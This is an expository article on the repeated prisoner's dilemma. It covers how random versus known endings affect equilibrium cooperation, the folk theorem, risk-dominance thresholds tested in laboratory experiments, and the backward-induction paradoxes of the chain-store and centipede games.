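# Long Repeated Games as a Stand-in for Endless Ones: How Many Rounds Sustain Cooperation, and What Changes in a Single Encounter

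## The prisoner's dilemma and the ways a series of rounds can end

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player earns more by exploiting the other, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both exploit than if neither does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the Rand Corporation in early 1950 and persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal. Confessing helps each suspect whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent. Social scientists have since used the game to model price competition, the tragedy of the commons, teamwork that nobody can monitor, and military spending by rivals.

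Most of those situations recur. A player who expects to meet the same partner again has an added reason to cooperate, since the partner can answer a defection today with a defection tomorrow. In theory, this reason can hold as long as no meeting is known to be the last, but it disappears when both players know which meeting will be the last, even if that meeting is a thousand rounds away. Real series of meetings, experiments and computer simulations all end, so it matters how long a finite series must be before it works like an endless one, and in what respect.

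### The single round

The prisoner's dilemma has two players, Row and Column. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are customarily called the temptation (5), the reward (3), the punishment (1) and the sucker's payoff (0). If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives Row more in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for Column. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. To reason this way, each player needs to know only their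 own payoffs, not how clever or selfish the other is.

Two further features of these payoffs matter once the game repeats. If the players took turns exploiting each other, each would average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation, so no such rotation beats cooperating. That average is still more than the 1 each gets from mutual defection, so each switch from defection to cooperation raises the joint total, from 2 to 5 and then from 5 to 6.

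Experimenters have used many different payoffs, and comparing their results requires a common scale. The usual one subtracts the punishment payoff from everything and divides by the difference between reward and punishment, so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Two numbers then describe the whole game:

- g = (temptation − reward) / (reward − punishment), the gain from defecting on a cooperator;
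- ℓ = (punishment − sucker's payoff) / (reward − punishment), the loss from being defected on.

For the payoffs above, g = (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1 and ℓ = (1 − 0)/(3 − 1) = 0.5. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 1 + g = 2, and the cooperator gets −ℓ = −0.5. This is the standard example, and the totals below use these units.

Rescaling the payoffs changes nothing in the theory, but people might care whether they are playing for 3 points or 300. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, checked this on pooled data from 15 papers and 2,415 subjects. They added the two constants used in the rescaling to their statistical model of first-round choices and found no significant effect of either. In their data, g runs from 0.09 to 2.57 and ℓ from 0.11 to 8. One of the experiments, by Kagel and Schley with 114 subjects, has exactly the values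 of the standard example, g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5.

### Strategies and equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

The single round that the players repeat is the stage game, and a complete series of rounds with one partner is a match (economists also say "supergame"). A strategy for a match is a complete plan that specifies a move for every possible history of play, including histories that would never occur if the player followed the plan. A player has 32 possible strategies in a match of two rounds and over two million in a match of three. Much of the theory uses only a few simple ones, two of which recur constantly.

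A player using grim trigger cooperates until anyone defects, and from then on defects for ever. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's previous move. When two such players meet, in any combination, both cooperate throughout and an observer cannot tell the strategies apart. Against a partner who always defects they again coincide: the player cooperates once, loses 0.5, and defects from the second round on. The difference appears when a partner defects once and then returns to cooperation. Here are five rounds against a partner who defects only in round 3 (C for cooperate, D for defect):

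| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | 5.5 |
| Its partner | C | C | D | C | C | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | 4.5 |
| Its partner | C | C | D | C | C | 4.5 |

If the partner had cooperated in every round, each player would have earned 5 points. By defecting once, the partner loses half a point against tit-for-tat and two points by round 5 against grim trigger, where the loss keeps growing for as long as the partner cooperates and gets no cooperation in return. Tit-for-tat became famous by winning both of the tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s between computer programs playing the repeated game. Its record since then is more mixed. It came fourteenth out of fifty in a tournament twenty years later that closely followed Axelrod's rules.

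Nash equilibrium is too lenient a standard for plans of this kind, because it only requires them to be sensible along the path that play takes. For example, one player might always defect, while the other plans to defect unless she has already cooperated twice, in which case she will cooperate. Neither can gain by changing plans, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The second player's plan to cooperate is foolish, but it doesn't affect the result because she never reaches the point where it applies. In 1965 Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the two strategies to be best replies to each other after every possible history. This rules out empty threats, which are punishments that a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

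Tit-for-tat generally fails this stricter test. If two players both use it and one defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in turn, and they continue to alternate between exploiting and being exploited. Each player then collects 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 over any two rounds. If the injured player had ignored the mistake, both would have returned to cooperating and collected 2. In a match likely to last, the injured player would therefore rather not retaliate, although tit-for-tat requires it. Grim trigger avoids this problem because both players defect for good once someone has defected, and defecting is the best reply to a partner who will defect regardless. Whether cooperating before that point is also a best reply depends on what the players know about the end of the match.

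### Four kinds of ending

A one-shot encounter is a single round between two parties who will not meet again. A diner deciding on a tip in a town she will never revisit is in roughly this position. Nothing she does can affect how the waiter treats her later, so the dominance argument applies unchanged, though some people cooperate anyway.

In a match with a known fixed horizon, the organiser sets the number of rounds, T, in advance and announces it. Both players know T, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. In theory, both defect in the last round because they have no later rounds to protect, and expecting this undermines cooperation in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) call this unraveling in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

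With a hidden fixed horizon, the organiser settles on T but does not tell the players. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, gives two reasons for caution about treating such a match as endless, even though no player can point to the last round. The experimenter cannot control what the players believe about the chance of a further round, so one subject may expect five more rounds and another fifty. The players also do not know each other's beliefs, which adds uncertainty that was not part of the intended game. Some designs fall between known and hidden horizons. In *Finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), one player receives the true number of rounds as a signal and the other receives a number five lower. Each knows that the match is finite and that the partner knows it too, but they have no commonly known last round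 from which to reason.

Hiding the end from the players may not be enough in theory to sustain cooperation. If they share knowledge of any upper limit on the number of rounds, they can reason backward from that limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and will live less than a thousand years, so he and a customer can be certain of fewer than a trillion transactions. It is hard to believe that this certainty should spoil their dealings today, but the example shows that players can be unsure when a game will end and still know that it cannot go past a certain round.

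A random ending meets the stricter condition. After each round, the match continues with a stated probability δ and stops with probability 1 − δ. There is no upper limit on the number of rounds, and however many the players have completed, the chance of another is still δ. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method in 1978, and it has become the usual way to study "infinitely repeated" games in the laboratory. Because the players know δ, the experimenter can control their beliefs about the future, which a hidden horizon does not allow.

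### Expected length, and why discounting gives the same sums

The players always play round 1. They reach round 2 with probability δ, round 3 with probability δ², and round t with probability δ^(t−1). The expected number of rounds is the sum of these probabilities:

L = 1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + …

Everything after the first term is δ times the whole series, so L = 1 + δL, which gives L = 1/(1 − δ). A continuation probability of 0.5 gives two rounds on average, 0.75 gives four, 0.9 gives ten, and 0.99 gives a hundred.

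Match lengths vary widely around the average. At δ = 0.75, a quarter of all matches stop after one round, and only about 13 percent go beyond seven. The main difference from a fixed horizon of the same length is that the expected number of remaining rounds doesn't fall as play continues. Players who reach round 4 can still expect four rounds, counting that one, just as they could at the start of round 1, while players in a known four-round match have only one left.

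Economists often describe endless games in another way, with no chance of stopping but with impatient players. A payoff one round away counts for only δ times as much as the same payoff now, as money due next year is worth less than money today when there is interest to be earned. Write u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on for a player's payoffs in successive rounds. The impatient player values the series at

u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …

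Under a random ending, the player receives u₂ only if the match reaches round 2, which happens with probability δ, receives u₃ only with probability δ², and so on. The expected total therefore equals the discounted sum, so anything proved about one game holds for the other, and δ can stand for either the discount factor or the probability of continuing. John Nash made this point in his comments on a draft of Flood's 1952 report. In ten sentences, which Flood printed as a footnote, he distinguished finite from indefinite repetition, noted that a chance of stopping is equivalent to a rate of interest, and described the strategy now known as grim trigger.

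The equivalence assumes that players are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payoff. A player who dislikes risk may treat a large uncertain total differently from a certain but discounted one. Experimenters can avoid this problem by paying only for the last round. Round t is the last with probability (1 − δ)δ^(t−1), so the rounds keep the same relative weights, and the player never adds up winnings across rounds. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) report in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory* that Sherstyuk and colleagues tried this payment rule and found no difference in behaviour.

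People can play differently under two endings even when the expected payoffs are the same. Fréchette and Yuksel kept δ at 0.75 and compared an ordinary random ending with a version in which the first four rounds were certain but their payoffs shrank by a quarter each round, and the game could end randomly only after that. The two versions are equivalent for a risk-neutral player, but subjects cooperated most under the ordinary random ending, and more of them defected throughout when the early rounds were certain and discounted.

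### What "stand-in" can mean

Whether a long match can stand in for an endless one depends on whether we compare payoffs, equilibria or behaviour.

As a claim about payoffs, the idea that a long repeated game can stand in for an endless one applies to strategies fixed in advance, whether or not a sensible player would choose them. For example, when tit-for-tat plays against a player who always defects, the claim holds if each player's average payoff per round over T rounds approaches their average in an endless match as T grows. The organiser of a computer tournament needs to know this, since the programs will play as written however many rounds there are.

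The claim about equilibria compares the strategy pairs that are stable in a match of T rounds with those that are stable when no round is known to be the last. Close payoffs do not guarantee similar equilibria, because a very small gain from changing strategy can break an equilibrium. Defecting on a cooperator in the final round of a thousand earns an extra 1 in total, or 0.001 per round, and under the strict definition that is enough to break an agreement to cooperate throughout. The comparison therefore depends on whether one requires exact best replies or accepts near-best replies, where no player could gain more than some small amount ε by changing strategy.

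The claim about behaviour can only be settled by watching players, and testing it takes care because raising δ both makes the future weigh more at every round and makes matches longer. People might cooperate more simply because they expect more rounds. Dal Bó therefore ran fixed matches as long as the expected length of his random-ending ones, so that the matches differed in how they ended. Normann and Wallace (2011), in *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma*, compared a known end, an unknown end and two random endings. The choice of measure also matters, because two kinds of match can produce the same average rate of cooperation even if players in one cooperate steadily and players in the other cooperate early and defect in the last few rounds.

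## Cooperation when no round is known to be the last

When the game ends at random, the chance of another round is always the same, so one comparison is enough to determine whether cooperation can last, whichever round the players have reached.

### When grim trigger is an equilibrium

Suppose that a player knows her partner is using grim trigger. If she cooperates throughout, he does too, and she earns 1 in each round for an expected total of 1/(1 − δ). If she defects in round 1, she earns 1 + g once. He then defects for ever, and her best reply is to defect as well, for 0 a round. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

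1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, or equivalently δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

In the standard example g = 1, so the threshold is δ = 0.5, or an expected match of only two rounds. At δ = 0.5 cooperating and defecting both earn 2, so the player is indifferent. At δ = 0.75 cooperating earns 4, while defecting still earns 2.

She can't do better by defecting later, because the comparison is the same in round 4 as in round 1. Grim trigger's punishment is also a best reply, so at or above the threshold, two players who use grim trigger are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

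Equivalently, cooperation holds if the expected number of further rounds, δ/(1 − δ), is at least g, because a defector gains g now and loses 1 in every later round.

No other strategy can sustain steady mutual cooperation at a lower δ than grim trigger, because a player can always secure 0 a round by defecting, and grim trigger already holds a defector to that. Milder strategies may need a higher δ. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once, accept being exploited in the next round, and then return to cooperation. In the standard example this earns her 2 − 0.5δ over the two rounds instead of 1 + δ, so it is unprofitable only if δ is at least 2/3. Players can sometimes sustain a less rewarding kind of cooperation below the grim-trigger threshold. For example, they can take turns exploiting each other and defect forever if either breaks the pattern, which is an equilibrium in the standard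 example if δ is at least 0.25.

### The folk theorem

Threats of this kind can support many other patterns of play. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem because they knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. James Friedman proved a version for subgame-perfect equilibria in 1971. He showed that if a feasible combination of average payoffs gives every player strictly more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game would, then for every δ close enough to 1, the endless game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with those payoffs.

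Feasible payoffs are the ones players can reach by mixing the outcomes of the stage game in some proportion. In the standard example, the four outcomes are worth (1, 1), (−0.5, 2), (2, −0.5) and (0, 0), and the feasible payoffs fill the four-sided figure with these corners. Under the theorem, players can reach every point in the figure exactly by coordinating on a public random signal, such as a coin toss both can see.

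Fudenberg and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986) extended the result to all feasible payoffs that are individually rational. A player's payoff is individually rational if it is at least as high as the lowest payoff the other players could force on that player, though the proof needs it to be strictly higher. The theorem covers every two-player game, but with more players it requires "full dimensionality", which means roughly that the players' payoffs can vary independently. In the prisoner's dilemma the two results coincide, because a player whose partner always defects can still get 0, the same payoff as in mutual defection.

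The proof for the prisoner's dilemma generalises the grim-trigger argument. The players agree on a sequence of moves that yields the chosen averages, and if anyone departs from it, both defect for ever. A player can gain only a limited amount by departing once. If the agreement is worth v > 0 a round to her, she gives up about δv/(1 − δ) in later rounds, which grows without limit as δ approaches 1 and so exceeds the gain when δ is high enough. In games where punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, the threat of endless punishment may not be credible, so the general proof uses punishments of limited length and, with more than two players, rewards those who carry them out.

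The theorem covers very unequal agreements. Suppose Row must cooperate in every round and Column only in every other round. With patient players, Column averages about 1.5 a round and Row only about 0.25, which is still better for her than mutual defection. Row is most tempted to break the agreement in a round when both are due to cooperate, because she could take 2 at once, and if she kept to the agreement, Column would defect against her in the next round. She keeps to it if δ is at least about 0.84.

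### Why patience is not enough

Always defecting is also an equilibrium for both players, however high δ is. If the partner will defect whatever happens, a player who cooperates loses ℓ and gains nothing later. A higher δ therefore makes cooperation possible, but does not by itself mean players should expect it.

Economists have often dealt with this by assuming that players settle on an equilibrium that is best for them. Jean Tirole, who called the multitude of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches", described this assumption as one natural method in his 1988 textbook on industrial organisation. But it leaves out the risk of misjudging a partner. The threshold g/(1 + g) was derived for a player who knows that her partner is using grim trigger. A real player usually has to guess, and if she guesses wrong she loses ℓ, which isn't in the threshold. Economists call this doubt about what the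 partner will do "strategic uncertainty".

To include ℓ, suppose each player chooses only between grim trigger and always defecting. The entries are the row player's expected totals for the match.

| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 1/(1 − δ) | −ℓ |
| **Always defect** | 1 + g | 0 |

If she thinks the two columns equally likely, grim trigger is the better choice when 1/(1 − δ) − ℓ ≥ 1 + g, which gives

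δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

Cooperation is then risk-dominant, a term that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in 1988 for the equilibrium strategy that does best when the other player is equally likely to make either choice. In the standard example the threshold is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, or an expected 2.5 rounds. Replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat would not change the table.

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the same threshold from axioms. Breitmoser (2013) explains in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* that these axioms require, among other things, that cooperation disappear as the sucker's payoff falls without limit, and that the gain from defecting and the loss from being defected on carry equal weight. The equal weighting is a choice, like the fifty-fifty belief. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners’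 other Dilemma*, reached the threshold again by comparing the riskiness of a cooperative equilibrium with the safety of always defecting.

One can drop the fifty-fifty assumption and ask how confident a player must be. Let p be the probability that her partner uses grim trigger. She is indifferent between the two strategies when

p = ℓ / (ℓ + 1/(1 − δ) − (1 + g)).

This is the required-belief index. It applies when δ is at least g/(1 + g); below that, always defecting is better whatever she believes, and the index is set at 1. In the standard example it falls quickly:

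| δ | Expected rounds | Required-belief index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.06 |

With ten expected rounds, a player who sees even a one-in-ten chance of meeting a conditional cooperator should start by cooperating.

### How well the thresholds predict behaviour

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested both thresholds on 266 New York University undergraduates. They fixed the temptation at 50 points, the punishment at 25 and the sucker's payoff at 12, and set the reward at 32, 40 or 48. The continuation probability was 0.5 or 0.75, which gave six treatments. Each subject stayed in one treatment and played between 23 and 77 matches, with a new random pairing for each match. Here are the treatments in order of the required-belief index, with the percentage of subjects who cooperated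 in the first round:

| Reward | δ | Thresholds met | Required-belief index | First match | All matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | Neither | 1 | 34 | 10 |
| 32 | 0.75 | Equilibrium only | 0.81 | 34 | 26 |
| 40 | 0.5 | Equilibrium only | 0.72 | 54 | 19 |
| 48 | 0.5 | Both | 0.38 | 57 | 39 |
| 40 | 0.75 | Both | 0.27 | 37 | 61 |
| 48 | 0.75 | Both | 0.16 | 57 | 85 |

The index predicts little in the first match, but differences emerge as subjects gain experience. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, first-round cooperation fell from 29 percent in matches that began within the first ten rounds of a session to under 6 percent in those that began after 110 to 120 rounds. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, the rate fell from 31 to 22 percent. Where cooperation was risk-dominant, the rate rose from 47 to 71 percent, although in three of those nine sessions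 fewer subjects cooperated in the last match than in the first.

In their later survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette sorted treatments from the 15 pooled papers by the same thresholds. By the seventh match, 49 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round in treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium, and 14 percent did in the others. Splitting the treatments by whether cooperation was risk dominant gave 56 and 16 percent. This isn't an independent check, since the pool includes the 2011 experiment, and 73 percent of the pooled subjects come from papers that one or both of them co-wrote. They report that the main results also hold in the data from other researchers.

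Cooperation rates vary a good deal around these averages, and much of the variation is due to ℓ. Blonski and colleagues ran one treatment with δ = 0.75, g = 1 and ℓ = 8. The equilibrium threshold is 0.5, as in the standard example, but a player needs to be 80 percent sure that her partner will cooperate, instead of 20 percent, and very few subjects cooperated. Risk dominance doesn't guarantee cooperation. It was satisfied in two treatments at δ = 0.875, yet 86 percent of subjects cooperated where g and ℓ were both one third, and only about a third did where g was 0.5 and ℓ was 3.5. High rates appear only when the index is low, and when cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, it is about as rare as in one-shot encounters.

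Subjects also seem to revise their estimates of how many other people cooperate. A subject was 12 percentage points more likely to open a match by cooperating if her partner in the previous match had done so, even though her new partner was usually someone else. Communication might change these estimates before play begins, and *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derives a different critical δ for players who can talk first.

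The reason behaviour changes near the risk-dominance threshold is less settled. Breitmoser reanalysed about 37,000 decisions from four experiments and found that first-round cooperation reached 50 percent almost exactly at the threshold. He attributes this to a different equilibrium, which exists only above the threshold and in which players choose at random after rounds where only one of them cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette dispute a later version of his claim that most experienced subjects randomise. They find that five simple non-random strategies, including grim trigger, tit-for-tat and always defecting, exactly reproduce 84 percent of experienced play in matches longer than one round.

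Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed doubt about the partner's strategy by telling subjects that they were playing a computer using grim trigger. With g = 1, the best policy was to cooperate throughout if δ was above 0.5 and to defect throughout if it was below. Among students, first-round cooperation rose from 10 percent at δ = 0.1 to 76 percent at δ = 0.7. This was a stronger response than in experiments where people play each other, so doubt about the partner probably holds cooperation back. But such doubt can't fully explain departures from theory, because only 2 percent of the students followed the best policy in every round of every match, and 52 percent tried cooperating at least once after their own defection had made the computer defect for good.

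### Nobody plays for ever

One objection is that no experiment, firm or person lasts forever. Selten and colleagues raised it in 1997 against random endings in the laboratory. Subjects who are certain that an experiment will be over within a year have an upper limit to reason back from, like the shopkeeper and his customer.

The threshold calculation also applies to matches that are certain to end eventually. In the standard example, grim trigger is an equilibrium at δ = 0.5, where fewer than one match in a thousand goes beyond ten rounds. The chance of continuing can also vary from round to round, as long as it is at least g/(1 + g) at every round the players might reach, because they can then always expect at least g further rounds.

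The chance of another round must be high enough at every round. If players know that from some date on it will be too low for any cooperation, they have nothing to protect in the round before that date, and cooperation unravels backward as it does from a known end. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore answer Selten's objection by considering what subjects believe. The unraveling argument requires subjects to think, at the last moment of the year, that another round is impossible, but people somehow still playing at that moment would have no reason to think so. Dal Bó and Fréchette concede that a server crash or an earthquake might stop the session, so the δ in subjects' minds may differ from the announced one. For that reason, they trust comparisons between treatments more than exact thresholds.

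Subjects predict the length of a match fairly accurately. When Dal Bó asked how many rounds to expect, the average guess was 1.96 at δ = 0.5 and 3.81 at δ = 0.75, where the correct answers are 2 and 4. Experience still affects how they play. According to the survey, a previous match of 15 rounds instead of five raises the chance of opening with cooperation by about six percentage points.

Subjects also respond to the possibility of another round. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens that the survey describes, players could choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not, and they cooperated more in the second case. Some people try to guess when the game will end even when the rules make it impossible to predict. A substantial minority of the subjects whom Duffy and colleagues paired with the grim-trigger computer began by cooperating and then defected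 in a round they apparently expected to be the last. They did this more often as they gained experience.

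## Why a known last round undoes cooperation in theory

When players know the game will end after round T, they have less future cooperation to protect after each round and none in the last, unlike in a game with a random ending. Game theorists work out the effect by backward induction, solving the last round first, then the round before it, and so on to the beginning.

### From three rounds to any number

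Suppose Row and Column play the standard example for three rounds, and both know that round 3 is the last. Whatever happened earlier, their choices in round 3 can affect only that round's payoffs. Defecting gives each a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0.

In round 2, Row can predict that Column will defect in round 3 whatever she does now. Her move therefore affects her payoff only in round 2, where defecting again gives her a higher payoff whichever move he makes. Column reasons in the same way, so both defect. The same reasoning applies in round 1, because both will defect in rounds 2 and 3 whatever happens first, so they defect in round 1 too. Each finishes with 0, whereas three rounds of cooperation would have given each of them 3.

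The step from round 3 to round 2 works for a game of any length. Suppose both players will defect in each of the last k rounds after every possible history. With k + 1 rounds left, the current move can't change anything later, so the players face what is effectively a one-shot game and defect in this round too. Since the claim is true for k = 1, it is true for k = 2, and so on up to T. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, both players therefore defect after every history.

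However, always defecting is not the best plan against every partner. Against tit-for-tat in a ten-round match, a player who always defects earns 2, while one who cooperates nine times and then defects earns 11. The result applies to plans that are best replies to each other. If Row plans to defect in round 10, Column does better to defect from round 9, which makes it better for Row to defect from round 8. These adjustments continue until both defect from the start.

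### Why an empty threat does not help

Nash equilibria allow empty threats, but a short proof shows that no threat, however severe, can sustain cooperation when the players know which round is the last.

For any pair of plans under which somebody cooperates at some point, there is a last round t in which this happens when both players follow their plans. If Row cooperates in round t, she gets 0 in every later round, because both players then defect. She could instead defect in round t and in every round after it. In round t, she would gain g = 1 if Column is cooperating and ℓ = 0.5 if he is defecting. She would lose nothing in later rounds, however Column responds, because a player who defects never gets less than 0. She would come out at least 0.5 ahead, so her original plan was not a best reply.

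So in every Nash equilibrium, both players defect in every round. The equilibria differ only in what the players would do if either had cooperated. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes that the same is true of correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately advises each player and neither can gain by ignoring the advice.

Neither proof depends on the size of T. In equilibrium, players defect in every round whether T is 10 or 1,000,000, although in the longer match each player forgoes a million points. Lengthening a match with a known end therefore does not bring its equilibria closer to those of the endless game. Each player's only equilibrium payoff is 0 for every T, whereas the equilibrium payoffs of the endless game expand to fill the whole region described by the folk theorem as δ approaches 1.

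Economists sometimes call this mismatch the "finite horizon paradox". Benoît and Krishna (1998) write in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* that attempts to resolve it account for much of the theory of repeated games. One response is to use the endless model anyway. Ariel Rubinstein argued in 1991 that players generally perceive a repeated game as endless, even when it is short and its length is known. Benoît and Krishna find it odd to suppose that otherwise rational players see twenty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma as endless. They add that the endless model gives little reason to expect the defections that experimenters typically observe near the end.

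### What the argument assumes

Backward induction requires that the players know T and are rational, that both facts are common knowledge, and that the players maximise exactly. A fact is common knowledge when both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without limit.

If the players don't know the number of rounds, T, or at least an upper limit on it, they have no last round from which to reason backward. The argument also requires each player to be sure that the other knows T. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of T can make cooperation possible.

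In the last round, assuming rationality means assuming only that a player prefers 2 to 1 and 0 to −0.5. Someone who would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit him doesn't have these preferences, even if the organiser pays out money in these proportions. For such a player the numbers in the table are wrong, so the argument doesn't apply.

The induction works only if players maximise their payoffs exactly, because it starts from the 1 point a player gains by defecting in the last round, however long the match. If players forgo a gain that small, the induction never starts.

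The argument relies most heavily on common knowledge of rationality. To defect in round 3 of the three-round match, Row needs only to be rational and to know that the round is the last. In round 2 she must also know that Column is rational and knows T. In round 1 she must also know that Column knows that she is rational and that she knows T, since otherwise she can't be sure what he will do in round 2. Each earlier round adds a layer, so a match of a thousand rounds requires 999 layers. If the players' knowledge of each other is only four layers deep, the argument rules out cooperation in the last five rounds but not in earlier ones.

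Even the single assumption that another player is rational can be hard to rely on when the stakes are high. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, described a choice between taking x dollars and leaving the decision to a stranger. The stranger can then either give both of them nothing or give the chooser a million dollars and take one dollar himself. A chooser who is certain that the stranger prefers a dollar to nothing should turn down any x below a million. Most people Rosenthal asked would have settled for less, even when he told them that the stranger was very sensible and that neither would learn the other's identity. He concluded that people do not treat others' rationality as absolutely dependable when a lot is at stake.

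### The chain store and the centipede

Reinhard Selten thought backward induction could be correct and still fail to describe what well-informed people would do. In his example, from *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), a chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market, and each sees everything that happened before. If one enters, the store either accepts the competition or fights it with low prices.

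| Competitor | Store | Competitor's payoff | Store's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | (no decision) | 1 | 5 |
| Enters | Accepts | 2 | 2 |
| Enters | Fights | 0 | 0 |

In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it accepts entry and earns 2 instead of fighting and earning 0. The twentieth competitor foresees this and enters. Fighting in the nineteenth town can't change what happens in the twentieth, so the store accepts entry there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town, back to the first. All 20 competitors enter and the store earns 40.

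A store manager might prefer to fight anyone who enters one of the first 17 towns and give way only in the last three. If this keeps the first 17 competitors out, the store earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. If ten of them enter anyway and the store fights them all, it still earns 41. Selten thought that well-informed players clearly couldn't be expected to follow the theory in this game, and he connected it with the same difficulty in the prisoner's dilemma with a known end. He proposed a theory of limited rationality rather than looking for a mistake in the induction. In his theory, people reach decisions at three levels: routine, imagination and reasoning.

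Rosenthal devised another game of this kind, which later became known as the centipede. Two players take turns, and at each turn the player whose move it is can stop the game or pass. Here are the payoffs for a four-move version of the form that Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, used:

| Play stops at | Who chooses | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | Ann | 2 | 1 |
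| Move 2 | Bob | 1 | 4 |
| Move 3 | Ann | 4 | 3 |
| Move 4 | Bob | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | | 6 | 5 |

At move 4, Bob stops because stopping gives him 6 and passing gives him 5. Ann expects this at move 3, so she stops for 4 instead of passing and getting 3. Bob therefore stops at move 2 for 4, and Ann stops at move 1, which leaves her with 2 and Bob with 1. They would have received 6 and 5 if both had always passed. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both players would gain from a long run of cooperation, but each wants to be the one who ends it.

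Rosenthal proposed that players should still reason backward but treat each other's later moves as uncertain. In his own, longer version of the game, he assumed for illustration that a player's probability of choosing the better option is 0.5 plus 0.4 times the difference in payoff, with the probability capped at 1. The last player gains 1 by stopping, so he stops with probability 0.9. The player before him therefore has an expected gain of only 0.7 from stopping, and she stops with probability 0.78. One move earlier, the gain is about a third and the probability about 0.64. The uncertainty accumulates as the reasoning moves backward, and passing becomes certain well before it reaches the first move.

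Rosenthal admitted that this exact rule, and the players' common knowledge of it, were hard to believe. But any rule under which players make serious mistakes less often than minor ones can have a similar effect, and he thought the chain store could deter most of its competitors in the same way. He also expected a firm to behave much the same early in a long but finite contest as it would in an endless one, even where the two games have very different equilibria.

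### What to believe after a surprising move

Suppose that Ann passes at move 1. Bob had expected her to stop, and his reason for stopping at move 2 is that he expects her to stop at move 3. But he used the same reasoning to predict both of her choices, and it was wrong about the first. If he now thinks that she will pass again with probability p, he can expect 3(1 − p) + 6p from passing and 4 from stopping, so he should pass if p is more than one third. Ann may foresee this and pass at move 1 in the hope of making him doubt that she will stop at move 3, in which case passing was not irrational.

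Ken Binmore raised this difficulty in 1987, claiming that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies once somebody had departed from them. In *The Backward Induction Paradox*, Pettit and Sugden (1989) raised a similar objection about a series of prisoner's dilemmas, where the surprising move is early cooperation. Philip Reny argued that in many games certain moves can't occur while the players' rationality remains common knowledge. According to these critics, the induction undermines itself. It predicts that Ann will stop because of what Bob would do if she passed, but if she passed, the players would no longer have the common knowledge of rationality on which his predicted response depends.

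Robert Aumann answered in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) by proving that players who have common knowledge of rationality reach the backward-induction outcome in any game of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The theorem uses a demanding notion that Aumann calls substantive rationality, which means that each player would choose rationally at every one of their moves, including moves they know the game will never reach. The theorem assumes that this is common knowledge when play begins. Ann and Bob therefore know at the start what each of them would do at moves 4, 3 and 2, so Ann stops at move 1 and Bob never has to interpret an unexpected move.

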